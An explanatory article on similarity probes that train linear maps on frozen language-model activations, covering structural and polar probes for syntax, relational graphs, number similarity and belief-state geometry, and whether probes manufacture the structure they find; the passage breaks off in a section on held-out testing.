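# Similarity probes on language-model activations: what a learned transformation can and cannot show

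## What is a similarity probe?

A similarity probe is a transformation that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors, without changing the model, so that distances or angles between the transformed vectors match a chosen measure of similarity. The measure might be how close two texts are in meaning, or how many steps separate two words in a parse tree, the diagram that links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. If the transformation also gives the right distances for texts outside its training set, the researchers can conclude something about what the model's vectors contain. How much they can conclude is harder to settle, mainly because the transformation is also trained and may owe part of its success to its training examples.

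"Similarity probe" is a descriptive name, not an established term. The best-known example is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning used in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) to reproduce parse-tree distances. The "cosine similarity probe" in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares a vector with the average of some positive examples and the average of some negative ones. Despite the similar name, it is a different method because it involves no trained transformation.

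### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings". The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations.

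Comparing two words takes one activation per word. Comparing two texts takes some way of turning many activations into a single vector, and the name for this step is pooling. EleutherAI's *attention probes*, a blog post from an AI research group, gives two common options: average the activations over the tokens, or keep only the last token's. For a text of T tokens the average is

h̄ = (1/T)(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T).

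The way a probe combines activations can change its score a good deal. In *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) studied speech encoders, which take in audio instead of the text a language model takes in. They trained linear maps to match spoken sentences with their written English versions. When they replaced a plain average over the audio frames with a learned weighting, the share of correct matches rose from 36% to 52% for one encoder and from 26% to 44% for another. The encoders had not changed, so a low score after averaging can reflect the averaging as much as the model.

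Two measures of closeness recur throughout the subject. Euclidean distance is ordinary straight-line distance, ‖h − h′‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates. Cosine similarity is

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖),

which depends only on the angle between the vectors. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to +1 for the same direction. For vectors of length 1 the two agree about which pairs are closest, because then ‖h − h′‖² = 2 − 2cos(h, h′). Either measure, applied directly to activations, gives a raw similarity. Large coordinates dominate it whether or not they have anything to do with the property of interest.

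### A distance with something to learn

A linear similarity probe puts a matrix B in front of the distance. B turns an activation h of d numbers into a vector Bh of k numbers, and the squared distance between two transformed activations is

‖B(h − h′)‖² = (h − h′)ᵀM(h − h′), with M = BᵀB.

The right-hand side follows from writing the squared length of a vector v as vᵀv. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) explains that one can either learn M, which defines a new distance on the original space, or learn B, which maps that space into a new one where the ordinary distance applies. *metric-learn* (2019), which describes a software library, points out that the distance is Euclidean when B is the identity matrix. The cosine between Bh and Bh′ also depends on B only through M.

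Usually k is smaller than d. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) treats the rows of B as directions in the model's space. Each number in Bh is the dot product of h with one row, so any part of h at right angles to all the rows is lost. Two very different activations can therefore map to the same point and have a distance of zero. With d = 4,096 and k = 10, B has 40,960 entries to learn and discards at least 4,086 dimensions.

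The mathematics is older than language models and belongs to metric learning, the field covered by *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013). A typical task in that field was to learn a distance that puts photographs of the same person close together. Researchers probing a language model learn a distance to find out about the model that produced the vectors, rather than to use the distance itself. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) attributes the difference between a probe and an ordinary task model mostly to the researcher's intent. It also gives the usual reason for keeping probes simple, which is that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data could learn any task, and researchers could then learn nothing about the vectors from its success.

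A similarity probe assigns a number to a pair of activations and is trained for a particular property. A classification probe assigns a label to a single activation, in the simplest case by taking its dot product with one learned direction. Raw similarity also assigns a number to a pair, but it involves no training for the property.

### Training and testing

The researcher first picks pairs of words or texts and a target for each pair, such as a tree distance, a human rating of similarity, or simply "same" or "different". The researcher then runs the texts through the frozen model and stores the activations from one layer. Training changes only B. In contrast, a system such as *Sentence-BERT* (2019) uses pooling and much the same training objectives but updates the language model's weights. This makes it better for comparing sentences, but it no longer measures the original model.

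There are several ways to train B, and they ask for different amounts of agreement with the target. Regression asks for the actual numbers. With a target distance t(i, j) for each pair, training looks for the B that minimises

Σ | t(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |.

*Prometheus Mind* (2026), a proposal for adding memory to frozen language models, applies regression to similarities instead. At the layer studied, different words had nearly identical activations, with an average similarity of 0.981. A trained projection lowered the average to 0.094, matching the target average. That match alone is weak evidence, because the averages can be equal even when the wrong pairs of words are similar.

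A probe trained on ranking only has to put the distances in the right order. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of family trees, metro maps and similar networks. They trained part of their probe to maximise Spearman's correlation between the transformed distances and the path lengths in the network. Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, so the scale of the distances doesn't matter. If the true distances are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe returns 0.1, 0.5 and 7, the ranking is perfect.

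A contrastive loss asks for less still: the training data need only show which items belong together. In the speech study each pooled recording passes through a linear map to give a vector zᵢ, which should lie closer to the embedding yⱼ of its own transcript than to those of other transcripts. The loss for one recording is

−log [ Σ(matching j) exp(20 · cos(zᵢ, yⱼ)) / Σ(all j) exp(20 · cos(zᵢ, yⱼ)) ],

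and it approaches zero as the matching transcripts come to dominate the sum at the bottom. The transcript embeddings come from a second frozen model, so the map connects two different spaces. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement for text and images, with one linear map on each side.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, worked with one model at a time and trained on triplets of word pairs. The first pair came from one sentence, the second from the same positions in a sentence with the same structure but different vocabulary, and the third from a sentence with a different structure. They trained a single linear layer, which reduced 2,048 numbers to 75 for the language model ELMo, to bring the first two pairs together and push the third away. For the third pair,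 they chose the candidate in each batch that was closest to the first pair despite its different structure.

Researchers then test the probe on held-out data, and what the test can show depends on what they hold out. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained on 30 networks per subject, each in 20 different wordings, and tested on 50 new networks. A probe could still do well on new networks by memorising facts about familiar names, so they also tested with new names and new phrasings. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier held out whole languages. For the largest encoder in one family, a map trained on the other languages averaged 33% on the held-out language, against 30% for maps trained on the test language itself. For another encoder, XEUS, the corresponding figures were 15% and 33%. Testing only on languages used in training would not have revealed that difference. The comparison somewhat favours the cross-language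 maps, because they had far more training data.

### A worked example

Suppose three texts have activations of just two numbers each:

P = (10, 1), Q = (−10, 1), R = (10, −1).

The second coordinate encodes meaning, so P and Q mean the same thing and R means something else. The first coordinate encodes something unrelated, perhaps topic or formatting, and is ten times as large. Let B = (0 1), the map that keeps only the second coordinate.

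| Pair | Same meaning? | Raw cosine | Cosine after B | Raw squared distance | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P–Q | yes | −0.98 | +1 | 400 | 0 |
| P–R | no | +0.98 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Q–R | no | −1 | −1 | 404 | 4 |

Raw cosine similarity makes the two texts with the same meaning look like opposites and two texts with different meanings look almost identical. The map reverses both results without adding anything to the activations.

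Training can find this map from the pairs. If B = (b₁ b₂), the squared distance between P and Q is 400b₁², and between P and R it is 4b₂². With targets of 0 and 4, the solution is b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1 (or −1, which gives the same distances). But if the researcher had instead labeled P and R alike and P and Q different, B = (0.1 0) would have fitted those targets perfectly too. Fitting the training pairs is therefore weak evidence for the map, and the researcher needs to test it on a fourth text. Suppose that text is S = (−10, −1), whose raw cosine with R is −0.98. The first map puts S exactly where R is, and the researcher can check whether S means what R means.

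Something close to this happens in real models. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, had three chat models play 30 written characters in 15-turn conversations and recorded the activation just before each reply. They measured how well the activations separated the characters using AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random activation of the right character above a random one of another character, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Llama-3.1-8B, comparing activations with their nearest neighbours by raw cosine scored 0.771. The same comparison after a projection onto ten learned directions scored 0.909, and a linear classification probe scored 0.972. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two models, with lower scores throughout.

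Sun and colleagues took the ten directions from the weights of a classification probe rather than training on distances, so their method is closely related to a similarity probe but not quite an instance of one. It serves the same purpose, though. When they instead projected the Llama activations onto the ten directions along which they vary most, the score dropped to 0.749, below raw cosine. The three texts show how this can happen, since they vary most along the first coordinate, which has nothing to do with meaning.

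The gap is not universal. When the same researchers tested the sentiment of single sentences, the learned projection changed the score by −0.024, +0.013 and −0.063 on the three models. They warn that the two settings differ in more than one way, including the amount of training data, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

### Present, located, usable, used

A good score on held-out data can seem to support four different claims about the model. Each needs its own evidence.

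| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| The information is present | Some function, however complex, recovers it from the activations of held-out examples |
| It is located here | Recovery succeeds from this layer, token or set of directions and fails from the others |
| A stated reader can use it | A function from a specified class, such as all linear maps, recovers it on held-out examples |
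| The model uses it | An intervention (an edit to the activations during a run) that changes this information and little else also changes what the model does |

A reader here is any specified class of functions that takes activations as input. The model's next layer is also a reader. If the model uses some information at a given layer, then the information is present there and later layers can read it. But information can be present and readable without the model using it. Papers often use words such as "encoded" without distinguishing between information that is present, readable or used. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) is more precise, and calls information "decodable" when a linear probe extracts it from a frozen model, meaning that a linear reader can use it. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* states that a probe only settles whether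 a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe".

*Lost in Context?* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) shows how much the choice of reader matters. The task was to decide whether two words in context have the same dictionary sense, with 20,000 pairs for training and 2,000 held out. On the same frozen vectors from the language model BERT, a linear classifier was right 63% of the time and a small neural network 86%. Judging by the linear classifier alone would badly underestimate what the vectors contain. On GPT-2's vectors, both readers were right about 60% of the time, but a different reader might do better.

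Two probes can both be called linear and still differ in what they can express. The linear classifier in that experiment received the two vectors side by side, so its output was one score for the first word plus another for the second. Such a sum cannot express whether two words match, which may account for much of the poor result. The squared distance ‖B(h − h′)‖² can, because it multiplies coordinates of one activation by coordinates of the other. This distance is therefore not a linear function of the activations, even though B is a linear map.

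The claim that a model uses the information a probe finds is the furthest from what the probe measures. According to Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, a reference page on interpretability methods, probe accuracy is an upper bound on what the model could extract linearly and no evidence that the model does so. The second point is right, but accuracy is not strictly an upper bound, since a probe with too little training data can fall short of the best linear map. In the three-text example, if the model's next step takes the dot product of the activation with (1, 0), its output is 10 for both P and R, and an edit that flips the sign of the second coordinate changes nothing. If the next step uses (0, 1) instead, the same edit changes the output from 1 to −1. The probe's scores are the same in both cases, so only the edit distinguishes them. Diego-Simón and colleagues tried this kind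 of edit on real models. They mapped a direction from the probe's space back into the model, added it to the activations during a run, and found that the model's predictions shifted.

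## What structure have similarity probes found?

### Distances in a parse tree

Similarity probes had their first strong results on grammar. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its parse tree, "chef" is one link from "was", because the chef was out of food. "Store" is four links from "was", even though the two words are adjacent in the sentence. Anyone who knows the distance between every pair of words in a sentence can redraw its tree by joining the pairs that are one link apart.

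Hewitt and Manning trained one matrix B for all sentences. They fitted the squared distance to the number of links because it worked better than the unsquared distance, and Pythagoras' theorem may explain why. If "chef" is one unit from "was", and "ran" is one further unit from "chef" at a right angle, then "ran" is √2 from "was". The squared distance is 2, which is the correct number of links. Any tree can be fitted exactly this way if each link has its own direction at right angles to all the others.

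Tree distances don't show which of two linked words depends on the other. To recover this, Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix B so that the squared length ‖Bh‖² of each word's transformed activation matched the word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root of the tree. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent one.

Hewitt and Manning probed ELMo and two sizes of BERT using the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with parse trees annotated by people. They converted the predicted distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Their main score is the percentage of links in the annotated tree that also appear in the predicted tree, ignoring direction.

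A score like this needs baselines, because simply joining each word to the next gets 48.9% of a parse tree's links right. The other baselines gave the probe some information about the words but no trained processing of their context. One used ELMo's word vectors from before the model adds context. Another replaced each word's vector with an average over the sentence, weighted towards nearby words. The last passed the word vectors through a layer with random weights.

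| Vectors | Links found (%) | Rank correlation, distance | Root found (%) | Rank correlation, depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (each word joined to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of word vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Word vectors through a random layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
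| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The most informative comparison is between ELMo's first layer and the random layer, which has the same capacity but no training. Training the layer accounts for the 17-point difference between them. The random layer's trees were mostly left-to-right chains with simple deviations, so its score of 59.8% reflects little grammar.

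The probe also needed surprisingly few dimensions. The activations had 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but raising the rank of B beyond 64 or 128 brought no further gain. Hewitt and Manning accept that a neural network trained as a parser would almost certainly recover more links from the same activations, but they were testing the stricter claim that one fixed distance on the model's space approximates all the tree distances. The table suggests that this kind of probe can recover tree structure, though it still gets roughly one link in five wrong.

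Chi and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. Across the eleven languages they tested, probes found 76.8% of links on average, compared with 52.9% for probes on a copy of the model with random attention weights. A probe trained on ten of the languages and tested on the eleventh still found 70.4%, so much of the geometry is shared across the languages.

French places some adjectives before the noun and others after it, so it can be used to test whether the probe depended on word order. Probes trained on languages that put nearly all adjectives before the noun found 84% of the French noun–adjective links where the adjective came first and 86% where it came second. A probe that had only learned a rule about adjective position should have done worse when the adjective came second.

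### Adding the type and direction of a relation

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have parse trees of the same shape. A distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish the subject of a verb from its object. Chi and colleagues found a hint that the vector between two words carries this information. When they plotted B(h_head − h_dependent) for many pairs of linked words, they saw clusters that largely matched the standard grammatical labels, although they had trained their probe only on distances.

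Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained for this directly. Write s = hᵢ − hⱼ for the difference between the activations of two linked words. Their polar probe keeps the structural probe's distance loss and adds a loss on angles:

average over pairs of links of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)², where t = 1 if s and s′ are links of the same type and t = 0 otherwise.

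The added term pulls all subject links toward one direction and all object links toward another, and it sets the two directions at right angles. After training, the researchers averaged the transformed links of each type to get a prototype. To classify a new link, they picked the prototype whose cosine with the link had the largest absolute value, and they used the cosine's sign to determine the direction of the relation.

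Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their probes on 11,827 sentences of English web text and scored them by AUC, here the chance that a link makes a smaller angle with a random link of its own type than with one of another type. At layer 16, averaged over types, the polar probe reached 95% and the structural probe 74%. The raw differences between word activations, with no probe, reached 80%. The researchers think the raw differences score this well because nouns, verbs and other word classes already sit in separate regions, so a noun minus a verb tends to point the same way in any sentence. The structural probe may do worse than no probe because its training depends on the length of a difference and ignores its direction. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights scored 50%, which is chance.

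The stricter test counts a link only if its endpoints, type and direction are all correct. On that test the probe scored 62.9% on Llama-2-7B, 60.6% on Mistral-7B and 70.2% on BERT-large. BERT is by far the smallest and oldest of the three, but it represents each word using the words on both sides, which probably helps with links to later words. The other two use only the words that come before.

With the angle loss, the probe recovered unlabeled trees only as well as the structural probe did, so the gain is specific to type and direction. The probe did best when it mapped Llama-2-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations to 128 dimensions.

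Diego-Simón and colleagues also wrote 100 sentences with clauses nested inside them, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot of the probe's space, the words of the main clause kept nearly the same arrangement with or without the nested material. This suggests that the geometry depends more on a word's grammatical role than on its position, though a plot of sentences built from one template is modest evidence.

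### Relations that the text itself sets up

In a 2026 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues asked whether the same distance-and-angle code holds for relations that a model must infer from its prompt. They used invented families and metro lines, which, unlike English grammar, were not in the model's training data.

They wrote descriptions in five domains.

| Domain | Example sentence | Relations |
|---|---|---|
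| Order of variables | *x* is greater than *z* | greater/less |
| Spatial layout | The ball is left of the plane | left/right, above/below |
| Social interaction | The pilot follows the teacher | follows/followed by, helps/helped by |
| Family tree | Amelia is the mother of James | parent and child, sibling |
| Metro map | The mall is one stop after the lake on line A | next/previous on each line |

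Each description corresponds to a graph, with the people or objects as points and the stated relations as links. The target distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest path. In the first three domains, a flat space can represent the whole graph exactly. Family trees and metro maps do not in general fit a flat space, so the probe can at best represent them correctly locally.

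To guard against shortcuts, the researchers shuffled the sentences of each description and chose at random between equivalent forms such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James". Related entities still tend to appear close together in the text, so a probe could succeed by measuring the distance between words. The researchers therefore ended every description with a list of all the entities in a fixed order, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and used only the activations of the names in that list. Those activations can contain information about the family only if the model has carried that information over from the description.

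#### How the probe represents a scene

Suppose the text places a ball to the left of a plane and below a shirt. A perfect polar code could place the transformed activations at

ball = (0, 0), plane = (1, 0), shirt = (0, 1).

The plane and the shirt are each at distance 1 from the ball and at distance √2 from each other, so the directly linked pairs are the closest, as they should be. The direction (1, 0) stands for "right of" and (0, 1) for "above". Subtracting the ball from the plane gives (1, 0), whose cosine with "right of" is 1 and with "above" is 0. Subtracting in the opposite order gives cosines of −1 and 0, which reverses the relation.

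Training looks for a B that produces such arrangements for all scenes at once. Let δᵢⱼ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ), and let p_r be a direction for relation type r, which training finds together with B. The loss is

(1 − Spearman correlation of ‖δᵢⱼ‖ with path length) + λ · average of (cos(δᵢⱼ, p_r) − m)²,

averaged over graphs, with λ = 5. The target m is +1 if relation r runs between i and j in the stated order, −1 if it runs the other way, and 0 if the link is of another type. The average in the second term covers only linked pairs. Siblings get no direction of their own, because the relation can hold among several people at once, and they count only in the distance term.

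Each domain has 30 training graphs in 20 wordings each, which gives only 600 short texts. With the default rank of 512 and activations of 4,096 numbers, B has about 2.1 million entries, far more than those texts could determine, so only the scores on the 50 held-out graphs count as evidence.

#### Scores on new graphs

On held-out graphs, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances peaked at about 0.80. The correlation for relation types peaked at about 0.50 to 0.70, depending on the domain. Both peaks fell around layers 12 to 15 of a 32-layer Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Scores stayed fairly high in the later layers, whereas scores for syntax had dropped off.

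The type score is better than it looks, at least for ordered variables. If four variables lie in perfect order on a line, the cosine is +1 or −1 for all twelve ordered pairs, but only six of those pairs are neighbours, and the target for the other six is 0. The rank correlation for this perfect arrangement is 0.71. If the score covers every pair, as its definition implies, then 0.70 in that domain is close to the maximum for a polar code. This maximum differs between domains, so comparing their type scores directly could be misleading.

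Family trees had fairly high type scores even in the earliest layers, where the model can have done little to combine the sentences. The researchers attribute this to first names, whose gender helps distinguish a mother from a father without the rest of the description. Metro maps had lower type scores, which peaked in later layers.

Probes trained on the same network with random weights scored close to zero at every layer. Another baseline, reported in the appendix, keeps the trained model but fixes B as the identity matrix and trains only the relation directions. Its distance scores were close to chance in all five domains, but its type scores were high for spatial layouts and family trees and near chance elsewhere. So the probe needs a learned B to recover distances, although in two domains much of the type information is available as directions in the raw activations. A baseline called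 "linear" was also near chance; it is presumably the same left-to-right chain used in the syntax studies.

#### Training, size and dimensions

To find out when the code appears during training, the researchers applied the probe to nine checkpoints (saved training snapshots) of the open model OLMo-7B. Both scores rose gradually and had not levelled off by the last checkpoint. They also rose with model size across the Pythia family, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the probe held at 128 dimensions. Untrained Pythia networks stayed near chance at every size, which suggests that the rise with size is not simply due to larger models having longer activation vectors.

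A rank of about 32 was enough for most of the performance. For ordered variables, type scores peaked at two dimensions, which makes sense because that domain has a single relation. The researchers also mapped each domain's relation directions back into the model's space and compared them. The domains mostly occupied separate directions, but spatial layouts and ordered variables overlapped considerably. A model might well handle "greater than" and "to the right of" in a related way, but the overlap doesn't establish this.

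#### New names, new wording and larger graphs

All the training graphs drew on the same 13 names per domain. When the researchers replaced these with 13 new names, such as "cat" and "table" in the spatial domain, performance fell substantially. Rewording the relations, for example from "left of" to "leftward of", caused a modest drop, as did removing the introductory prompt. All scores remained well above the random baseline. Some of the map is therefore general, but some appears to be tied to the training names, which is a reason not to treat scores on familiar names as a measure of how well the model represents relations between arbitrary things.

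A probe trained on the plain spatial descriptions also worked on more natural texts written by a language model, scoring well above chance and above the untrained network. Results were similar for a version of these texts in English, French, Italian and Spanish.

Scores fell as graphs grew, even though the researchers trained a new probe for each size. For the relation types in social interactions and metro maps, adding just two entities cut the score by more than half. The researchers point out that the number of possible graphs grows very quickly with the number of entities, which makes decoding harder. Alternatively, the model itself may represent larger scenes less accurately. The probe's scores are compatible with either explanation.

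#### Do the scores go with right answers?

The researchers then asked the Llama model questions about 500 graphs, such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?", and recorded the logit of the correct answer, the score from which the model computes that answer's probability. After adjusting for graph complexity, they found that this logit tended to be lower on graphs where the probe made larger errors in relation type. It did not correlate with the probe's errors in distance.

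If the two parts of the polar code work together, it is strange that the probe recovers distances best, yet they have no measurable connection to the model's answers. One possible reason is that the question names the relation, so answering it depends more on type. Another is that the model doesn't rely on these distances at all. The correlation for types is more encouraging, but it could also arise because descriptions the model understands clearly produce both good geometry and good answers.

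The steering test goes further by changing the activations. For a relation direction p_r in the probe's space, the researchers computed v = B†p_r, where B† is the pseudo-inverse of B. When B can produce p_r exactly, v is the shortest vector that it maps to p_r. They then edited the activation of the correct answer's token during a run,

h ← h + αsv,

where α sets the strength and s is +1 or −1. In the middle layers, adding the direction reliably raised the probability of the correct answer and subtracting it lowered that probability. The effect was weaker in early and late layers.

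The test compares adding v with subtracting v, but the researchers report no control run with a random direction of the same length or with the direction of a different relation. Adding and subtracting a small vector in almost any direction would push the output in opposite ways. The consistent sign of the effect is some evidence for the specific direction, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret without those controls.

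### Numbers as strings and as quantities

With parse trees and scenes, the researcher has one kind of similarity in mind. Numbers have at least two obvious kinds, which can give different results. For example, 785 is closer to 791 as a quantity but closer to 685 as a string of digits, because only one digit differs.

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, measured string distance as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one number into the other. For quantities they used a distance from psychology that depends on ratios, reflecting the fact that people distinguish large numbers less finely. Apart from a tiny constant that handles zero, it is

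d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

which simplifies to 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. By this measure 785 and 791 are 0.008 apart and 785 and 685 are 0.127 apart. The string distances are 2 and 1, in the opposite order.

Researchers first asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, numerical distance and string distance together accounted for about 73% of the variation in the ratings. Numerical distance alone accounted for 61% and string distance alone for 21%. Telling the model to treat the numbers as integers increased the influence of numerical distance, and telling it to treat them as strings increased the influence of string distance, but neither instruction removed the other influence.

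They trained two linear probes on layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B to look for the same mixture inside a model. These are related to similarity probes, but instead of comparing two transformed activations, each reads a single activation and predicts a distance from it. The activation comes from the last token of a prompt that contains both numbers and asks for a rating. A good score therefore means that the activation contains information about the relation between the numbers, but not necessarily that the model represents the numbers as points separated by those distances.

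The researchers trained on 9,500 random pairs and tested on all 250,000 combinations of 500 numbers. Each number from 0 to 999 appeared in about 19 training pairs on average, so the test mostly used new pairs of numbers that had already appeared in training.

| Probe trained to predict | Correlation with quantity distance | Correlation with string distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity distance | 0.917 | 0.393 |
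| String distance | 0.527 | 0.650 |

Each probe correlated best with its own target but also correlated with the other one. Some of this overlap is expected, because numbers with similar digits are often close in size, and the two distances themselves correlate at 0.266. If that explained all of the overlap, the quantity probe should correlate with string distance at about 0.917 × 0.266 = 0.24, and the string probe with quantity distance at about 0.17. The actual figures are 0.39 and 0.53. The excess supports the claim by Marjieh and colleagues that the activation mixes the two kinds of similarity and that a linear map only partly separates them.

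Because the prompt asks for a similarity rating, the last activation may reflect the answer the model is about to give. That would explain why the probes and the ratings show a similar mixture. The behaviour also appears in a task that doesn't ask for a rating. When the researchers asked which of two test tubes had the concentration closest to a target, with options chosen as in the 785 example, Llama-3.1-8B picked the digit-matching wrong answer 37% of the time with three digits and 47% with five. GPT-4o did so in well under 1% of cases. The researchers did not edit the activations, so it remains a conjecture that the string information is connected to these mistakes.

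### Beliefs about a hidden state

The targets so far come from linguists, psychologists or prompt writers, and a language model need not organise its activations around any of them. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, instead derived a target from what a model needs to predict well. They used data from small random processes whose rules they knew completely, so they could calculate the probability an ideal predictor would assign to each hidden state of the process after any sequence of tokens.

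One such process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states: "0 next", "1 next" and "random next". Before seeing any token, an observer who knows the rules gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first token is 1, either it was the fixed 1 and the random bit comes next, or it was the random bit and 0 comes next. The first case is twice as likely, so the probabilities of the three states, in that order, become (1/3, 0, 2/3). If a second 1 follows, the observer knows that the next token is 0, and the probabilities become (1, 0, 0).

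A belief state is such a list of probabilities. In general, if η is the current belief and the token x arrives, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where the entry in row i and column j of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. Multiplying by the column of ones, **1**, adds up the entries, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty.

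Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token of a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states and three tokens, and its belief states form an intricate fractal in the triangle. They then used linear regression to fit an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant:

b ≈ Wa + c,

where a is an activation of 64 numbers and b is the correct belief for the same sequence. This again differs slightly from a similarity probe, because the targets are positions in the triangle. Once the positions are right, though, the distances between them are right too.

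Using the map, Shai and colleagues found the fractal in a two-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional space. A regression with 64 inputs might be able to produce many shapes, so they ran controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and found a similar error on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, keeping the target's overall shape, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also sharpened gradually over training, which rules out the network's architecture or its random starting weights as the source.

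On Mess3, distances between the ideal next-token predictions explain the geometry about as well as distances between beliefs do, so the result could reflect only the network's training task. A second process, which repeatedly produces two random bits and then a token indicating whether they differ, separates beliefs from next-token predictions. An ideal observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones.

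For this process, distances between the transformed activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, and distances between next-token predictions with an R² of 0.31. The network had therefore kept distinctions that don't affect its next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues explain that these distinctions can matter later, because two beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token may give different predictions for the one after it.

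They could not recover the 36 belief states from any single layer of this network. The map worked only when they joined the activations of all the layers into one vector, whereas on Mess3 the final layer had been enough. So a probe restricted to one layer can miss a geometry that a linear map on several layers recovers very well.

The theory predicts that a good predictor keeps this information, but it doesn't require the information to be represented linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second process perfectly without a linear representation of the beliefs. The linear form is thus an empirical finding about networks that learn by gradient descent. The paper also mentions work that found the same geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time.

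These processes have at most five hidden states and three tokens. In natural language, the possible hidden states would far outnumber the dimensions of an activation, so a model could only keep a compressed version of its beliefs. The test on small processes was clean because researchers could compute the correct beliefs to train the map on, which they could not do for natural language.

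## Could the probe have produced the structure itself?

### Any structure fits a small training set

If the training examples are few enough, a probe's matrix B can reproduce any structure, including a random one.

To see why, write n activations of d numbers each as the columns of a matrix H, and write the points they should map to as the columns of a matrix Y. Suppose the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. This is possible whenever n is at most d. The pseudo-inverse H⁺ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ then satisfies H⁺H = I, so the matrix

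B = YH⁺

gives BH = YH⁺H = Y. Every activation lands exactly on its target. The argument never mentions what Y contains, so the targets could come from a random number generator.

Limiting the probe to a low rank may not prevent it from producing the structure itself. Five dimensions are enough to give the distances among six people in a family tree any ranking. Since the training loss never compares people from different families, the probe can use the same five dimensions for every family in the training set.

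The semantic probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues has 2,097,152 parameters, which is enough to produce the structure itself. Their 600 training texts have at most six entities each, so they give at most 3,600 activations. If these are linearly independent, some matrix B of this size would perfectly fit a random graph for every text.

A treebank contains far more words than an activation has dimensions, so B can't exactly fit arbitrary trees for all its sentences. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) trained structural probes on BERT-large to reproduce randomly generated trees for English sentences. Even on the training sentences, the predictions correlated with the random trees at only 0.242 for distance and 0.206 for depth. For real parse trees, the correlations on held-out sentences were 0.843 and 0.856. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect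 that part of the 0.242 comes from general properties of trees. For example, two neighbours of the same word are always two links apart.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also reduced the memorisation. Any B is the product of a rotation, a rescaling of each dimension, and a second rotation that doesn't affect distances. They dropped the second rotation and trained the other two parts separately. This lowered the random-tree correlations to 0.220 and 0.136 but left the scores for real syntax almost unchanged.

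### Held-out pairs, words and relations

Testing on new pairs rules out a probe that has memorised its training pairs. But if the words in those new pairs also appeared in training, the probe can still pass by learning one position per word. For a thousand words, a thousand learned positions determine the distances between all 499,500 pairs.

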